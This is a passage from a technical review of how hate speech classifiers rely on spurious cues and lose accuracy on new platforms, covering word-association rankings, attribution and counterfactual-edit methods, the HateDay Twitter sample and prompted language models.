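| HateBERT, synonyms | 77.2 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| HateBERT, implied statements | 76.4 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

The implied statements raised the scores on the other datasets by 4.5 to 6.2 points but hardly changed those on IHC. The synonym version gained much less, which suggests that the written-out meaning accounts for most of the improvement. The scores on the other datasets were still 11 to 19 points below those on IHC. An earlier method that needs no implied statements scored higher on SBIC with BERT, at 65.2, so spelling out the meaning isn't the only way to improve transfer.

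### When style is legitimate evidence

People who hate a group often swear at it, so a classifier that ignored style would lose useful information. In the Founta data, 8% of tweets with a keyword are hateful, compared with 3% of those without. The link is weak but real, and whether a classifier should use it depends on whether it also holds within the community whose posts it will classify.

Suppose that in each of two communities, 1% of posts are hateful and 30% of the hateful posts contain swearing. Swearing also appears in 5% of harmless posts in the first community and 30% in the second. A swear word then raises the chance that a post is hateful from 1% to 5.7% in the first community but leaves it at 1% in the second. If a classifier trained on the first community flagged every post with swearing, it would wrongly flag 30% of harmless posts in the second. Even in the first, about 94%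 of posts with swearing are harmless, so a swear word can add to other evidence but can't justify a flag by itself.

Some details of style are more informative because they distinguish uses of the same word. Davidson and colleagues point out that the n-word ending in "-er" is generally a racist insult, while African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously. In their data, the "-er" form was about equally rare in black-aligned and white-aligned tweets, but the "-a" form was fifteen times as common in black-aligned tweets. A classifier that treats the spellings differently is using style legitimately, though it will still make mistakes when a victim repeats an insult or a white user uses the "-a" form to address a Black user.

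Grammar can also be part of the meaning. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are more likely to appear in statements about what a group always does than in those about what is happening to it now. They contrast "Jews always support terror instability" with "Jews currently fear displaying their faith in public". The word "always" turns an accusation into a claim about the whole group, so a classifier that gives it weight there is responding to content as well as style. In "I always forget my keys", the word should not affect the score.

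## How to find what a classifier relies on

Counting words shows whether a feature, such as the word "always", is correlated with the hate label in the data. To learn whether a trained classifier uses that feature as a shortcut, researchers have to change the text and see how the classifier's score changes, or trace the score back to particular words.

Counting how often a feature occurs with a label doesn't show whether a classifier relies on that feature. In an experiment on another task, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, to classify whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the first sentence contained "there", "was", "is" or "are" and the second contained "no" or "none", the odds of the contradiction label were 5.4 times as high as in other pairs. A language model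 then rewrote 78 such pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by about 7 percentage points on average, while RoBERTa's hardly changed, so only BERT used the pattern, although both models had learned from data that contained it.

Ravuru and Srivastava have weaker evidence for their most striking example, pairs with a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second. These pairs had ten times the usual odds of contradiction, and they concluded that neither model used this cue. But they had only 27 usable rewrites, and the average fall of 7.4 points was as large as the fall for some patterns they counted as used. They estimated that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

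### Counting words in the data

The formula for pointwise mutual information (PMI), the score that turned up the football words in the Waseem dataset, can also be written as

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

This version compares the share of hateful posts among those containing the word with the share among all posts. In the earlier two-platform example, 700 of the 2,000 posts are hateful, 900 contain the marker, and 490 are hateful and contain it. The marker's PMI with the hate label is log₂ (0.544 / 0.35), or 0.64. Within each platform, the marker is equally common in hateful and harmless posts, so its PMI is log₂ 1, or zero.

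The odds ratio, which Ravuru and Srivastava use, shows the same pattern. The odds of hate are 490 to 410 with the marker and 210 to 890 without it, which gives a ratio of 5.1, but within each platform the ratio is 1. Such a confounder can be found only if the dataset records which platform each post came from and someone thinks to split the data by it.

Ramponi and Tonelli had such a record for Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and built their ranking in five steps.

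1. They put the text in lower case, replaced user names and web addresses with placeholders, and deleted duplicate posts. The Twitter dataset lost 10,911 posts, and some tweets had more than 100 copies, enough to distort the ranking of the words in them.
2. They split the posts into the word pieces that BERT uses and calculated each piece's PMI with the hate label, separately for each platform. They gave extra weight to strong links and set negative scores to zero, because those are unreliable in small collections.
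3. They rescaled the scores on each platform to run from 0 to 1.
4. They took logarithms to make the scores less skewed, and averaged them over the four platforms.
5. Two annotators sorted the 200 highest-scoring pieces into the four types described earlier, authentic or spurious and identity-related or not.

The table shows some of the ten highest-ranked pieces, leaving out slurs and word fragments.

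| Platform | Pieces in the top ten (rank) |
|---|---|
| Reddit | "gay" (7), "women" (8), "f*cking" (10) |
| Twitter | "hate" (2), "rt" (3), "[user]" (5), "idiot" (6), "trump" (7) |
| Gab | "white" (1), "jews" (2), "islam" (6), "muslim" (7) |
| Stormfront | "white" (2), "black" (3), "jews" (5), "race" (9) |
| Average of all four | "white" (2), "black" (3), "jews" (4), "hate" (5), "women" (7), "people" (8) |

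Averaging favours word pieces that predict hate on several platforms over platform-specific ones like "rt". The plural ending "-s", which BERT splits off from words missing from its vocabulary, ranks first. People who attack groups often write about them in the plural, though the ending itself is not hateful.

The average therefore filters out patterns specific to one platform, but not biases that all four share. If hateful posts everywhere mention Jews more often than harmless posts do, "jews" stays near the top. The annotators had to identify these cases by hand, and they agreed that 122 of the 200 pieces were spurious, 40 of them identity terms. The other 82 include "people" and "yeah", but also "genocide" and "murdered", which are relevant to whether a post about an ethnic group is hateful.

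The averaging also makes platform shortcuts harder to find. The printed formula can't be exactly what Ramponi and Tonelli calculated, because the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, yet their cut-off for the top 200 is 0.33. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm would keep the scores between 0 and 1. If they did that, a piece with the highest possible score on one platform and zero on the other three would average 0.25, which is below the cut-off. Their published list of spurious pieces doesn't contain "rt", although a wrongly flagged retweet is one of their opening examples. The averaging may have excluded it, or the annotators may have disagreed about it, since the list has only the pieces on which they agreed. Either way, the masking experiments based on that list left "rt" in the training data.

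### Highlighting the words behind a score

Word attribution gives each word in a post a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. The simplest method, occlusion, blanks out one word at a time and records the change in score. If a post scores 0.90 with the word "Muslims" and 0.35 without it, the word's contribution is 0.55.

Other methods use gradients. A neural network represents each word i as a list of numbers, xᵢ, and the gradient ∇ᵢf measures how fast the score f would change if those numbers changed slightly. The size of the gradient shows how sensitive the score is to a word, but not whether the word raises or lowers it. Multiplying the gradient by the word's own numbers gives a result with a sign:

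attribution(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ.

When a classifier is very sure of its answer, small changes barely affect the score, so even a decisive word can get a number near zero. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by moving from a blank text b to the real post x in m steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

attribution(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) × Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)).

LIME, another common method, blanks out many random sets of words and fits a simple model that adds up one weight per word.

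These methods can contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four methods explained the same BERT classifier's verdict on a sentence from a film review. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it lowest and the fourth ranked it near the middle. Someone checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for either answer, depending on the method they used.

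Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods by planting shortcuts in training data. They inserted made-up words into copies of real texts, including Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and made those words determine the label. Classifiers trained on the altered data were right on almost 100% of test texts with a planted shortcut, while classifiers trained on the original data were right on 50%, no better than chance. The researchers therefore knew which words the classifiers trained on altered data were using, and could check whether each attribution method ranked those words at the top. Some popular settings of these methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. A team that suspects its classifier relies on a marker like "rt" can run the same check on that classifier before trusting an attribution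 method's results.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on real identity terms. They took comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion without using a slur, and measured how much a model's probability changed, on average, when they swapped the group for another. They then checked whether 16 versions of attribution gave the identity term a high score in the comments where the swap changed the probability most. Occlusion worked best for BERT, and methods based on the size of the gradient worked best for Qwen3-4B, a small language model prompted with a definition of hate speech.

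For Qwen, 4,000 predictions on comments about race were split into halves by the gradient on the identity term. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half. Asking a language model directly whether a prediction was biased worked much less well. Qwen itself judged only 86 of the 4,000 predictions to be biased, and swapping the group changed those less than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked out 399 predictions, which changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

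Part of the difference between the halves may come from the model's confidence and have little to do with identity. When confidence is very high, every word gets a small gradient and almost no edit changes the prediction, so the split may partly separate high-confidence predictions from low-confidence ones. The method worked best with raw gradients and less well when Wang and colleagues rescaled them, which would fit this explanation. Either way, moderators can use the highlights to decide which predictions to check.

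Attribution methods are less useful for choosing between classifiers. Wang and colleagues used them to rank ordinary and debiased models by the average attribution on identity terms. No method consistently matched the much simpler approach of swapping the groups in a few hundred comments and measuring the change. The researchers suggest that debiasing alters how a model's attributions behave, so scores from two models may not be comparable.

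### Editing the text

A counterfactual edit removes a suspected cue from a post and leaves the correct label unchanged. If the classifier's score changes, the classifier was using something that the edit removed. The identity swap in HateCheck is the simplest case. Deleting words from the training data and retraining, as Wiegand and colleagues did with the Waseem tweets, does not test the original classifier, because it produces a new one that can learn other cues in place of the deleted words.

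The method depends on the correct label staying the same when one group is swapped for another. The label may change, because some hateful rhetoric has its intended meaning only when it is about a particular group, as *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* points out.

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates the search, from finding possible cues to testing them with edits. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark with about 269,000 training comments labelled as toxic or not. The benchmark also records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white), but UNMASK does not use these labels.

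#### How UNMASK proposes and filters patterns

OpenAI's GPT-4o reads comments in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it suggests up to five surface patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the comments, and GPT-4o corrects it. On a sample of 5,000 comments, this produced 1,695 suggestions. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 223.

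UNMASK then runs each pattern on the sample and applies Fisher's exact test, which estimates how likely chance alone is to produce such a strong link between pattern and label. It corrects for the large number of patterns tested. It keeps a pattern only if the odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the link reappears in the 30% of comments held back from the sample. It then merges patterns that tend to occur together, scores those that remain by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and selects the ten best.

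The previous steps examine only the data. The first check on the classifier uses comments that contain a pattern but lack its usual label, such as harmless comments that mention a religion. If the classifier labels these toxic more often than harmless comments without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the final test.

#### How it tests whether the classifier uses them

GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern, with instructions to keep the right label and not simply to substitute a synonym. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label y over the n accepted pairs:

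Δp = (1/n) × Σⱼ [ p(y | edited textⱼ) − p(y | original textⱼ) ].

UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the probability of "toxic" falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. All ten patterns met both conditions in both classifiers. The table gives the change in probability in percentage points.

| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
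| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
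| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

A change of −48.5 means that BERT's average probability was 48.5 percentage points lower for the edited comments than for the originals, for example 31.5% instead of 80%. Six of the patterns contain words for identities on the benchmark's list, and together they cover every identity on it except male and female. The pattern about social issues is related to gender but contains no words for an identity. The last two patterns in the table and the insults have no counterpart on the list, so a researcher who checked only the eight listed identities would have missed them.

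Counting single words would have missed the identities. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by PMI on the same benchmark, the top ten were all insults. One of UNMASK's patterns can combine many religious words into one feature, which is far more common than any one of those words.

#### What the shifts mean

The shifts are larger than each pattern's separate effect because, when a comment contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them together and the whole change counts towards each one. For example, if an edit removes both an insult and the name of the religious group it targets, the full fall is counted for both patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the figures as upper limits. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and preserved the others, all of the ten patterns except interjections still had a significant effect on BERT.

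Removing cues one at a time can miss cues that the classifier uses. For example, retweets often contain both "RT" and a user-name placeholder, and either may be enough for a classifier to recognise a retweet. If so, deleting only "RT" would not change the classifier's output, because the placeholder remains.

Edits can also make a comment less toxic, in which case the classifier is right to lower its score. One reviewer checked 50 of the CivilComments edits and found that 49 had kept the right label. That is reassuring overall, but the sample included only five edits per pattern. The problem is most likely with insults, because a comment whose only offence is calling someone an idiot is no longer toxic once the insult is removed.

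A more basic doubt is that UNMASK can establish that a classifier depends on a pattern, but the judgement that the pattern is spurious comes from GPT-4o's initial guess. That guess was wrong for the insults, which had the largest effect of the ten. The benchmark defines toxicity in terms of rudeness, so calling someone stupid is good evidence for the label, and therefore an authentic feature under Ramponi and Tonelli's distinction.

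Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 patterns on film reviews, and none counted as used. Words like "excellent" and "terrible" predicted whether a review was positive or negative, but removing them hardly changed BERT's answer. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that the final test filters out legitimate features, because such words are what the task measures. But reviewers usually express their verdict in several ways, so BERT may have relied on the rest of the text. If the test filtered out legitimate features in general, the insults should have failed it too.

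### Patterns longer than a word

Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, looked for shortcuts in phrases and sentence structure. For each of nine hate speech datasets, they used a program to learn a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building sentences from smaller parts, without human analysis of the sentences. They then calculated how much information each type of phrase gave about the hate label.

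Of 180 examined patterns with a strong link to hate, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the" and "any other", 7.2% were hashtags before insults, 6.7% were phrases about aggressive actions and 2.8% were text in capitals. The remaining three quarters had no common theme. In HASOC, a dataset from a 2019 competition, one type of phrase, with examples such as "Trump is" and "ban this world cup", appeared in 557 hateful posts and only 19 harmless ones. This grammatical pattern apparently reflected the topics of that year.

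To test whether classifiers used the patterns, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called relative spuriousness. Let D be the fall in a classifier's probability for the label when a pattern is removed. Then

relative spuriousness = D(classifier trained on this dataset) − average D(classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets).

If removing "Trump is" lowers the HASOC classifier's probability by 0.30 but the average classifier's by only 0.05, the pattern scores 0.25. A genuine sign of hate should affect all the classifiers' predictions, while an accident of one dataset should mainly affect those of the classifier trained on it.

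Most of the patterns scored between 0 and 0.2, the level at which Zhang and colleagues treated a pattern as a bias worth correcting. Even phrases that occurred almost only in hateful posts usually had little effect on the classifier. The researchers think a pretrained language model can partly ignore these phrases because they carry no hateful meaning. Identity words could have a much larger effect. Hiding the identity word changed a BERT classifier's probability by 0.76 on average in four harmless Stormfront sentences that it had wrongly flagged. Those sentences are not typical, because the researchers picked them from errors that their method had corrected.

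A pattern with a low score can still be spurious. If all nine datasets contain the same bias, the two terms of the formula cancel and the score is near zero. The ranking averaged over platforms has the same limitation. The measure can also make a valid pattern look spurious, such as a phrase that counts as hateful under only one dataset's definition.

### Cues spread over many words

Tests of single words and phrases can miss a shortcut made of many weak cues. For example, a classifier might add up evidence on the log-odds scale, and a post might contain 20 harmless words typical of a hateful forum, each adding 0.1. Together they raise the predicted probability of hate from 12% to 50%. Removing any one of them lowers it to 47.5%, a drop of 2.5 points, which is below UNMASK's threshold of 3 points. An attribution method would highlight the whole post faintly, and a person looking at the highlights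 would see no pattern.

Rewriting the entire post in another style would remove all 20 cues at once, but it would also change many other things, so a fall in the score would no longer identify the cause. Bastings and colleagues similarly doubt that anyone could recognise even a simple grammatical rule about word position from a dozen highlighted words.

UNMASK covers only patterns that GPT-4o suggests and that fit into a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it does not cover topic, style or class imbalance. A platform might be recognisable from a combination of common subjects, sentence length and missing apostrophes that nobody would think to write as a rule. Training a second program to guess the platform from the text would show whether the posts contain such a signal, but not whether the hate speech classifier uses it. Testing the classifier on posts from other platforms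 can reveal that it relies on such a signal, even if nobody has identified the signal, but a lower score there can have other causes.

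## What happens to accuracy on a new platform or community

A hate speech classifier can score 0.98 on held-out posts from its own source and do little better than chance on posts from elsewhere. Shortcuts can cause this drop, but so can a change in how common hate is or in what counts as hate.

### Four platforms compared

In 2024, Sheth and colleagues trained five existing classifiers on posts from one platform at a time (Gab, Reddit, Twitter or YouTube) and tested each on all four. The table shows HateBERT's macro-F1 scores, with those on the training platform in bold.

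| Trained on | Tested on Gab | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | **0.89** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Reddit | 0.52 | **0.98** | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Twitter | 0.63 | 0.62 | **0.86** | 0.59 |
| YouTube | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | **0.84** |

HateBERT averaged 0.89 on its training platform and 0.61 on the other three. Labeling each tweet by coin toss would score about 0.47, so training on Reddit helped very little on Twitter.

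The other four classifiers averaged between 0.50 and 0.62 on platforms they weren't trained on. PEACE, which was designed for new platforms, had the best average and the smallest fall, about 17 points compared with 28 for HateBERT. But it fell less mostly because it started lower, averaging only 0.79 on its training platforms.

Yin and Zubiaga had already described similar losses in their 2021 review. Performance fell by more than 30 points when older neural networks were trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another, and by 2 to 30 points for BERT.

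Sheth and colleagues' Reddit set probably includes comments from other platforms. Their description of it matches Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and their set has 37,164 posts, nearly as many as the whole collection. If it does include other platforms, the fall from 0.98 to 0.51 is not due only to leaving Reddit, and differences in labelling may account for much of it.

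Gab and Twitter allow a cleaner comparison because both sets of posts come from the HateXplain project, where the same annotators followed the same instructions. HateBERT scored 0.86 on the tweets after training on tweets and 0.63 after training on Gab posts. It scored 0.89 on the Gab posts after training on Gab posts and 0.63 after training on tweets.

Even this pair differs in more than platform. The hateful share is 75.5% on Gab and 26.5% on Twitter, and offensive posts appear to be counted differently in the two figures, so the label may not mean quite the same thing on both platforms.

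### Why a score falls

#### Hate becomes rarer

Let r be a classifier's recall, f its false positive rate and p the share of posts that are hateful. Then

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

The table applies this to a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.84 |
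| 1% | 14% | 0.61 |
| 0.29% (the average on Twitter) | 4% | 0.53 |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row and uses no shortcut. Its macro-F1 still falls when the share of hateful posts drops from 50% to 1%, by almost as much as HateBERT's fell on average when the platform changed. When 1% of posts are hateful, the classifier's false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.8% for half of its flags to be right.

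Hateful posts are not rare in Sheth and colleagues' data, however, so prevalence can explain much less of the losses there. HateBERT, trained on Gab, had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on Gab and 0.63 on Twitter. With unchanged error rates, the change in prevalence would lower the score most if HateBERT caught every hateful Gab post and all its errors were false positives. Its false positive rate on Gab would then be about 30%, and the same rates would give a macro-F1 of about 0.77 on the tweets. At least 14 of the 26 points it lost must therefore come from higher error rates on tweets, as judged by the labels.

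#### Hate means something else

A change in the definition of hate speech can lower a classifier's score as much as a change of platform. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) uses a HateXplain test set with 594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal posts. A classifier that flagged exactly the 594 hateful posts would have a macro-F1 of 1, but the same flags would score only 0.71 if offensive posts also counted as hateful.

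Definitions of hate speech differ in which groups they protect. In Paschalides and colleagues' four datasets, one definition leaves out attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals, while another covers hostility towards anyone because of an innate characteristic.

#### The classifier makes new errors

Any drop in performance that remains after accounting for differences in the prevalence and definition of hate speech is a real loss of ability. It may come from shortcuts that no longer work, and also from vocabulary missing from the classifier's training data, such as a local insult. The 14-point drop that remains when HateBERT is moved from Gab to Twitter could reflect both, plus any mismatch in how the labels were merged.

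Precision and recall are somewhat more informative separately than combined in an F1 score. When the fine-tuned classifiers in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) moved from explicit to implicit hate, their recall stayed at 0.99 or higher while precision was about 0.70. These figures give a respectable F1 score of about 0.82, but a program that flagged every post would get about the same result on a test set where 70% of the posts are hateful.

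### A representative day on Twitter

Most transfer tests use datasets that researchers built by searching for hate. Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to test classifiers on ordinary tweets. They took all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and randomly sampled 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Three annotators for each language or country practised on older datasets until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha. They then labelled every tweet in their sample as hateful, offensive or neutral, and named the target of each hateful one.

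The team tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, two prompted language models and Perspective's "identity attack" score. They also ran these systems on academic datasets and HateCheck. Average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on the academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. The table shows Perspective's scores because Perspective was the only trained classifier they ran on every sample.

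| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4 | | 6.5 |

English has more hate speech datasets than any other language, yet its score on real tweets is close to those for Arabic and Indonesian. The score for French hardly falls between the academic datasets and HateDay. These differences don't appear on HateCheck, where every supported language scores about 90 or more.

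#### Communities that share a language

Perspective's average precision was 42.9% on tweets from India but only 12.3% on tweets from the United States. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this is because academic datasets better cover the kinds of hate common in India. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, while political hate was prominent in the American sample and rare in the datasets. Across the 12 samples, average precision rose with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but not with the amount of labelled data.

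Prevalence could explain the Indian result more simply. About 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.5% of the American ones, a ratio of 3.4. Perspective's score was 3.5 times as high on the Indian tweets. A random ranking's score equals the prevalence, so Perspective scored about 25 times better than chance in both countries. The correlation across 12 samples can't separate the two explanations.

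Although only about 0.3% of the Nigerian tweets were hateful, the best open classifier reached 30.9%, while Perspective reached 8.6%. Prevalence can't explain that gap, because both systems were tested on the same tweets. The open classifier was built for Nigerian Twitter, and HateDay's guidelines drew partly on the definition behind the classifier's training data. It therefore had the advantage of a familiar community and definition, but the result doesn't show which mattered more.

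These figures rest on few hateful tweets, as few as 31 in the Kenyan sample.

#### Which hateful tweets the classifiers missed

Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best classifier for that language or country did not place it in the top 1% of scores. Political hate was over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7. Religious hate was under-represented in 10 and racial hate in 8. Tweets that annotators had disagreed on were also more common among the misses.

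Classifiers miss political hate partly because some were trained on a different definition of hate speech. "Greens are vermin" is hateful under HateDay's rules, but if a classifier's training definition excludes political groups, ignoring the phrase would be correct under that definition. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues avoids this mismatch because it leaves out political hate, yet no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

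#### How much ability is left

Low precision on Twitter can hide how well a classifier ranks posts. In the 2026 study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all hateful tweets, 16 times as many as would be expected from a random ranking. But only about one in 22 tweets flagged at that cut-off would be hateful.

Recall and the false positive rate are better measures here, because neither depends directly on prevalence. In HateDay, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Nearly all of the reviewed tweets would be harmless, so the false positive rate would be about 10% or more, at least twice that of the classifier in the worked example. The rarity of hateful tweets therefore explains much of the sharp drop in precision, but the classifiers were also worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones than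 their scores on academic datasets suggest.

The ranking is still useful to moderators. If they reviewed the 1% of tweets that the HateDay classifiers ranked highest, they would find between 20% and 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

A prompted language model isn't trained for this task on one platform's dataset, so there is no drop in accuracy to measure when it is used on another. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained on posts from the dataset that both are tested on. In the study by Sheth and colleagues, GPT-4, given a few examples from each platform, scored between 0.63 and 0.67. That was slightly better than HateBERT on unfamiliar platforms, but more than 20 points below HateBERT on the platform it was trained on.

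Two years later, the gap is much smaller when models only have to decide whether a post is hateful. Paschalides and colleagues tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on four English datasets, with each dataset's definition in the prompt. One of the datasets, Dynamic, consists of texts that annotators wrote to fool classifiers. For comparison, they fine-tuned DistilBERT on three of the datasets, after removing training posts that were copies or small edits of test posts. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

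| | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same dataset | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | |

DistilBERT did as badly as earlier models on datasets it was not trained on. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck, where a program that never flagged anything would score 0.24. It transferred well only from Dynamic to HateCheck (0.85), both of which consist of texts that people wrote to test classifiers.

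Compared with a DistilBERT trained on the same dataset it was tested on, Sol scored higher on Dynamic, came within about four points on HateXplain, and was 12 to 14 points behind on Measuring Hate Speech. It is possible to match the Measuring Hate Speech labels without training on that dataset, since Decider, a 2-billion-parameter model that picks from a list of supplied answers, scored 0.80 there without doing so. Decider did much worse than Sol on the other three datasets, so no model was best on all four.

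#### Leaving one dataset out

Another way to measure the gap is to train a language model on many datasets and hold one back. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, converted 36 English datasets into questions and answers and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 650,000 examples. They then repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out one of the nine test datasets. The table's last column averages their scores on the five tasks where the model only decides whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous.

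| | All 17 tasks | Five yes-or-no detection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on the other datasets | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained on all datasets | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted only | 55.3 | 74.6 |

Leaving the test dataset out of training lowered the score by 14 points across all 17 tasks, but by only five points on the five detection tasks. Most of the larger drop comes from tasks that use one dataset's own categories or require something other than a verdict. For instance, HatEval's annotators counted a post as "targeted" only if it attacked an individual, while annotators of other datasets also counted attacks on groups. A model could not infer HatEval's rule from general knowledge of hate speech. On the HatEval tasks that include this question, the score rose from 29 to 80 when the training data included HatEval's own training posts.

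The HatEval results also show that training on a dataset's own data does not always help. When classifying tweets as hateful or not, the model scored 58.1 with a prompt alone and 56.8 after training on all datasets, including HatEval. GPT-5-mini scored 66.8. Yin and Zubiaga describe an older result on the same test tweets, where BERT did better after training on another team's dataset than on HatEval's own.

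The five-point gap is for a new dataset, which may come from a platform the model has already seen. When HatEval was left out, for example, the model still trained on more than a dozen other Twitter datasets. The breadth of the training data probably matters too. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* found in 2023 that combining datasets made classifiers more robust, even with the amount of data held constant. A new language is a harder test. Full training on the English datasets lowered Qwen's classification scores in other languages compared with prompting alone.

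*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026), which distinguishes the loss caused by a new dataset from that caused by a new language, argues that prompting does not avoid the problem. Part of its main evidence is an earlier comparison on 16 text classification datasets, in which fine-tuned models mostly beat prompted ones. The newer results suggest that the gap is now smaller and depends heavily on the task being tested.

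#### The errors that remain

The most visible fault of current models is that they flag too many posts as hateful. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct. GPT-6 Sol was more balanced, catching 78% of them, and 64% of its flags were correct.

Many of the false alarms are offensive posts. When Paschalides and colleagues asked Sol to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, it labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful. Its macro-F1 was 0.60, while a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences, trained on HateXplain's labels, reached 0.64. Sol surely understands the posts better, but the simple classifier had learned from examples of how these particular annotators applied the labels.

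Prompted models also mistake normal posts for hateful ones, not just offensive posts. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues removed the offensive posts from HateXplain and asked several models to separate hateful posts from normal ones. GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 98% and a precision of 62%, which implies that it flagged about 45% of the normal posts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure was about 29%. These models are older and smaller than Sol, and some of the labels may be wrong. The normal posts are also unusually hard, because HateXplain was built by searching for posts with abusive words. But when Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on random tweets, where such posts are rare, it still reached high recall only with very low precision.

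If the models' only problem were using the wrong definition, giving them the right one should help. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on seven smaller models and found 8 significant improvements, 8 significant declines and 12 unclear results. Adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Splitting the definition into separate questions, a simpler version of the checklists in *xList-Hate* (2026), helped in only a fifth of comparisons. But annotators don't always follow their own guidelines, and no exact definition was published for HateXplain, so the researchers had to borrow one. A model could therefore apply the definition it was given correctly and still be marked wrong.

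The accuracy of specialised moderation models also varies widely between datasets. In *PersonaHate*, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3 on posts written by language models and 55.5 on the human-written comments of Measuring Hate Speech. The replication study *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* also found that detectors did much worse on human-written posts. A high score on generated hate is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a real platform, although the two kinds of test set also differ in their labels and in their share of hateful text.

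#### Whether the models had seen the test posts

Paschalides and colleagues used four datasets that had all been public for years, and they acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the test data. Edman and colleagues distinguish between training data that includes a post's text, which is very likely for public tweets, and training data that includes both the text and its label, which would let a model recall the answer.

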